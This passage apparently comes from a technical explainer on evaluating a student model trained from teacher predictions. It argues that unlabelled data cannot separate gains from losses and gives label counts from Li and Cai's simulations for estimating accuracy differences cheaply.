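The two worlds have the same inputs, teacher predictions and student predictions. Dropping v hurts the student in the first world, where the teacher was right about v, and helps it in the second, where the teacher had v backwards. Any method that uses only unlabelled data must either give the same answer in both worlds or guess, so in at least one of them it will be wrong at least half the time.

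This result concerns the comparison with the teacher, since Li and Cai measure the student's gain relative to the teacher's error and their example has no untuned model. For the comparison with the untuned model, a shorter argument gives the same conclusion on yes-or-no items. Wherever the student and the untuned model disagree, exactly one of them is right. Reversing the true answers to those items would therefore swap the student's corrections and losses without changing any model's predictions.

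A modest number of true labels is often enough to tell gains from losses. In Li and Cai's simulations, which used a linear student and artificial data, about 100 labels did this 90% of the time when every teacher's gain depended on the same unknown quantity. When each gain depended on a separate unknown, the number of labels needed grew with the number of teachers, from 175 for 2 teachers to 749 for 256.

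Experimenters who pay for true labels can also save money by labelling only the items on which the student and the untuned model disagree, because the other items don't affect the difference in accuracy between the two. If they disagree on 10% of 9,700 yes-or-no items, about 970 need labels. Comparing the student with the teacher and the controls also requires labels for the items on which any of them disagrees with the student.
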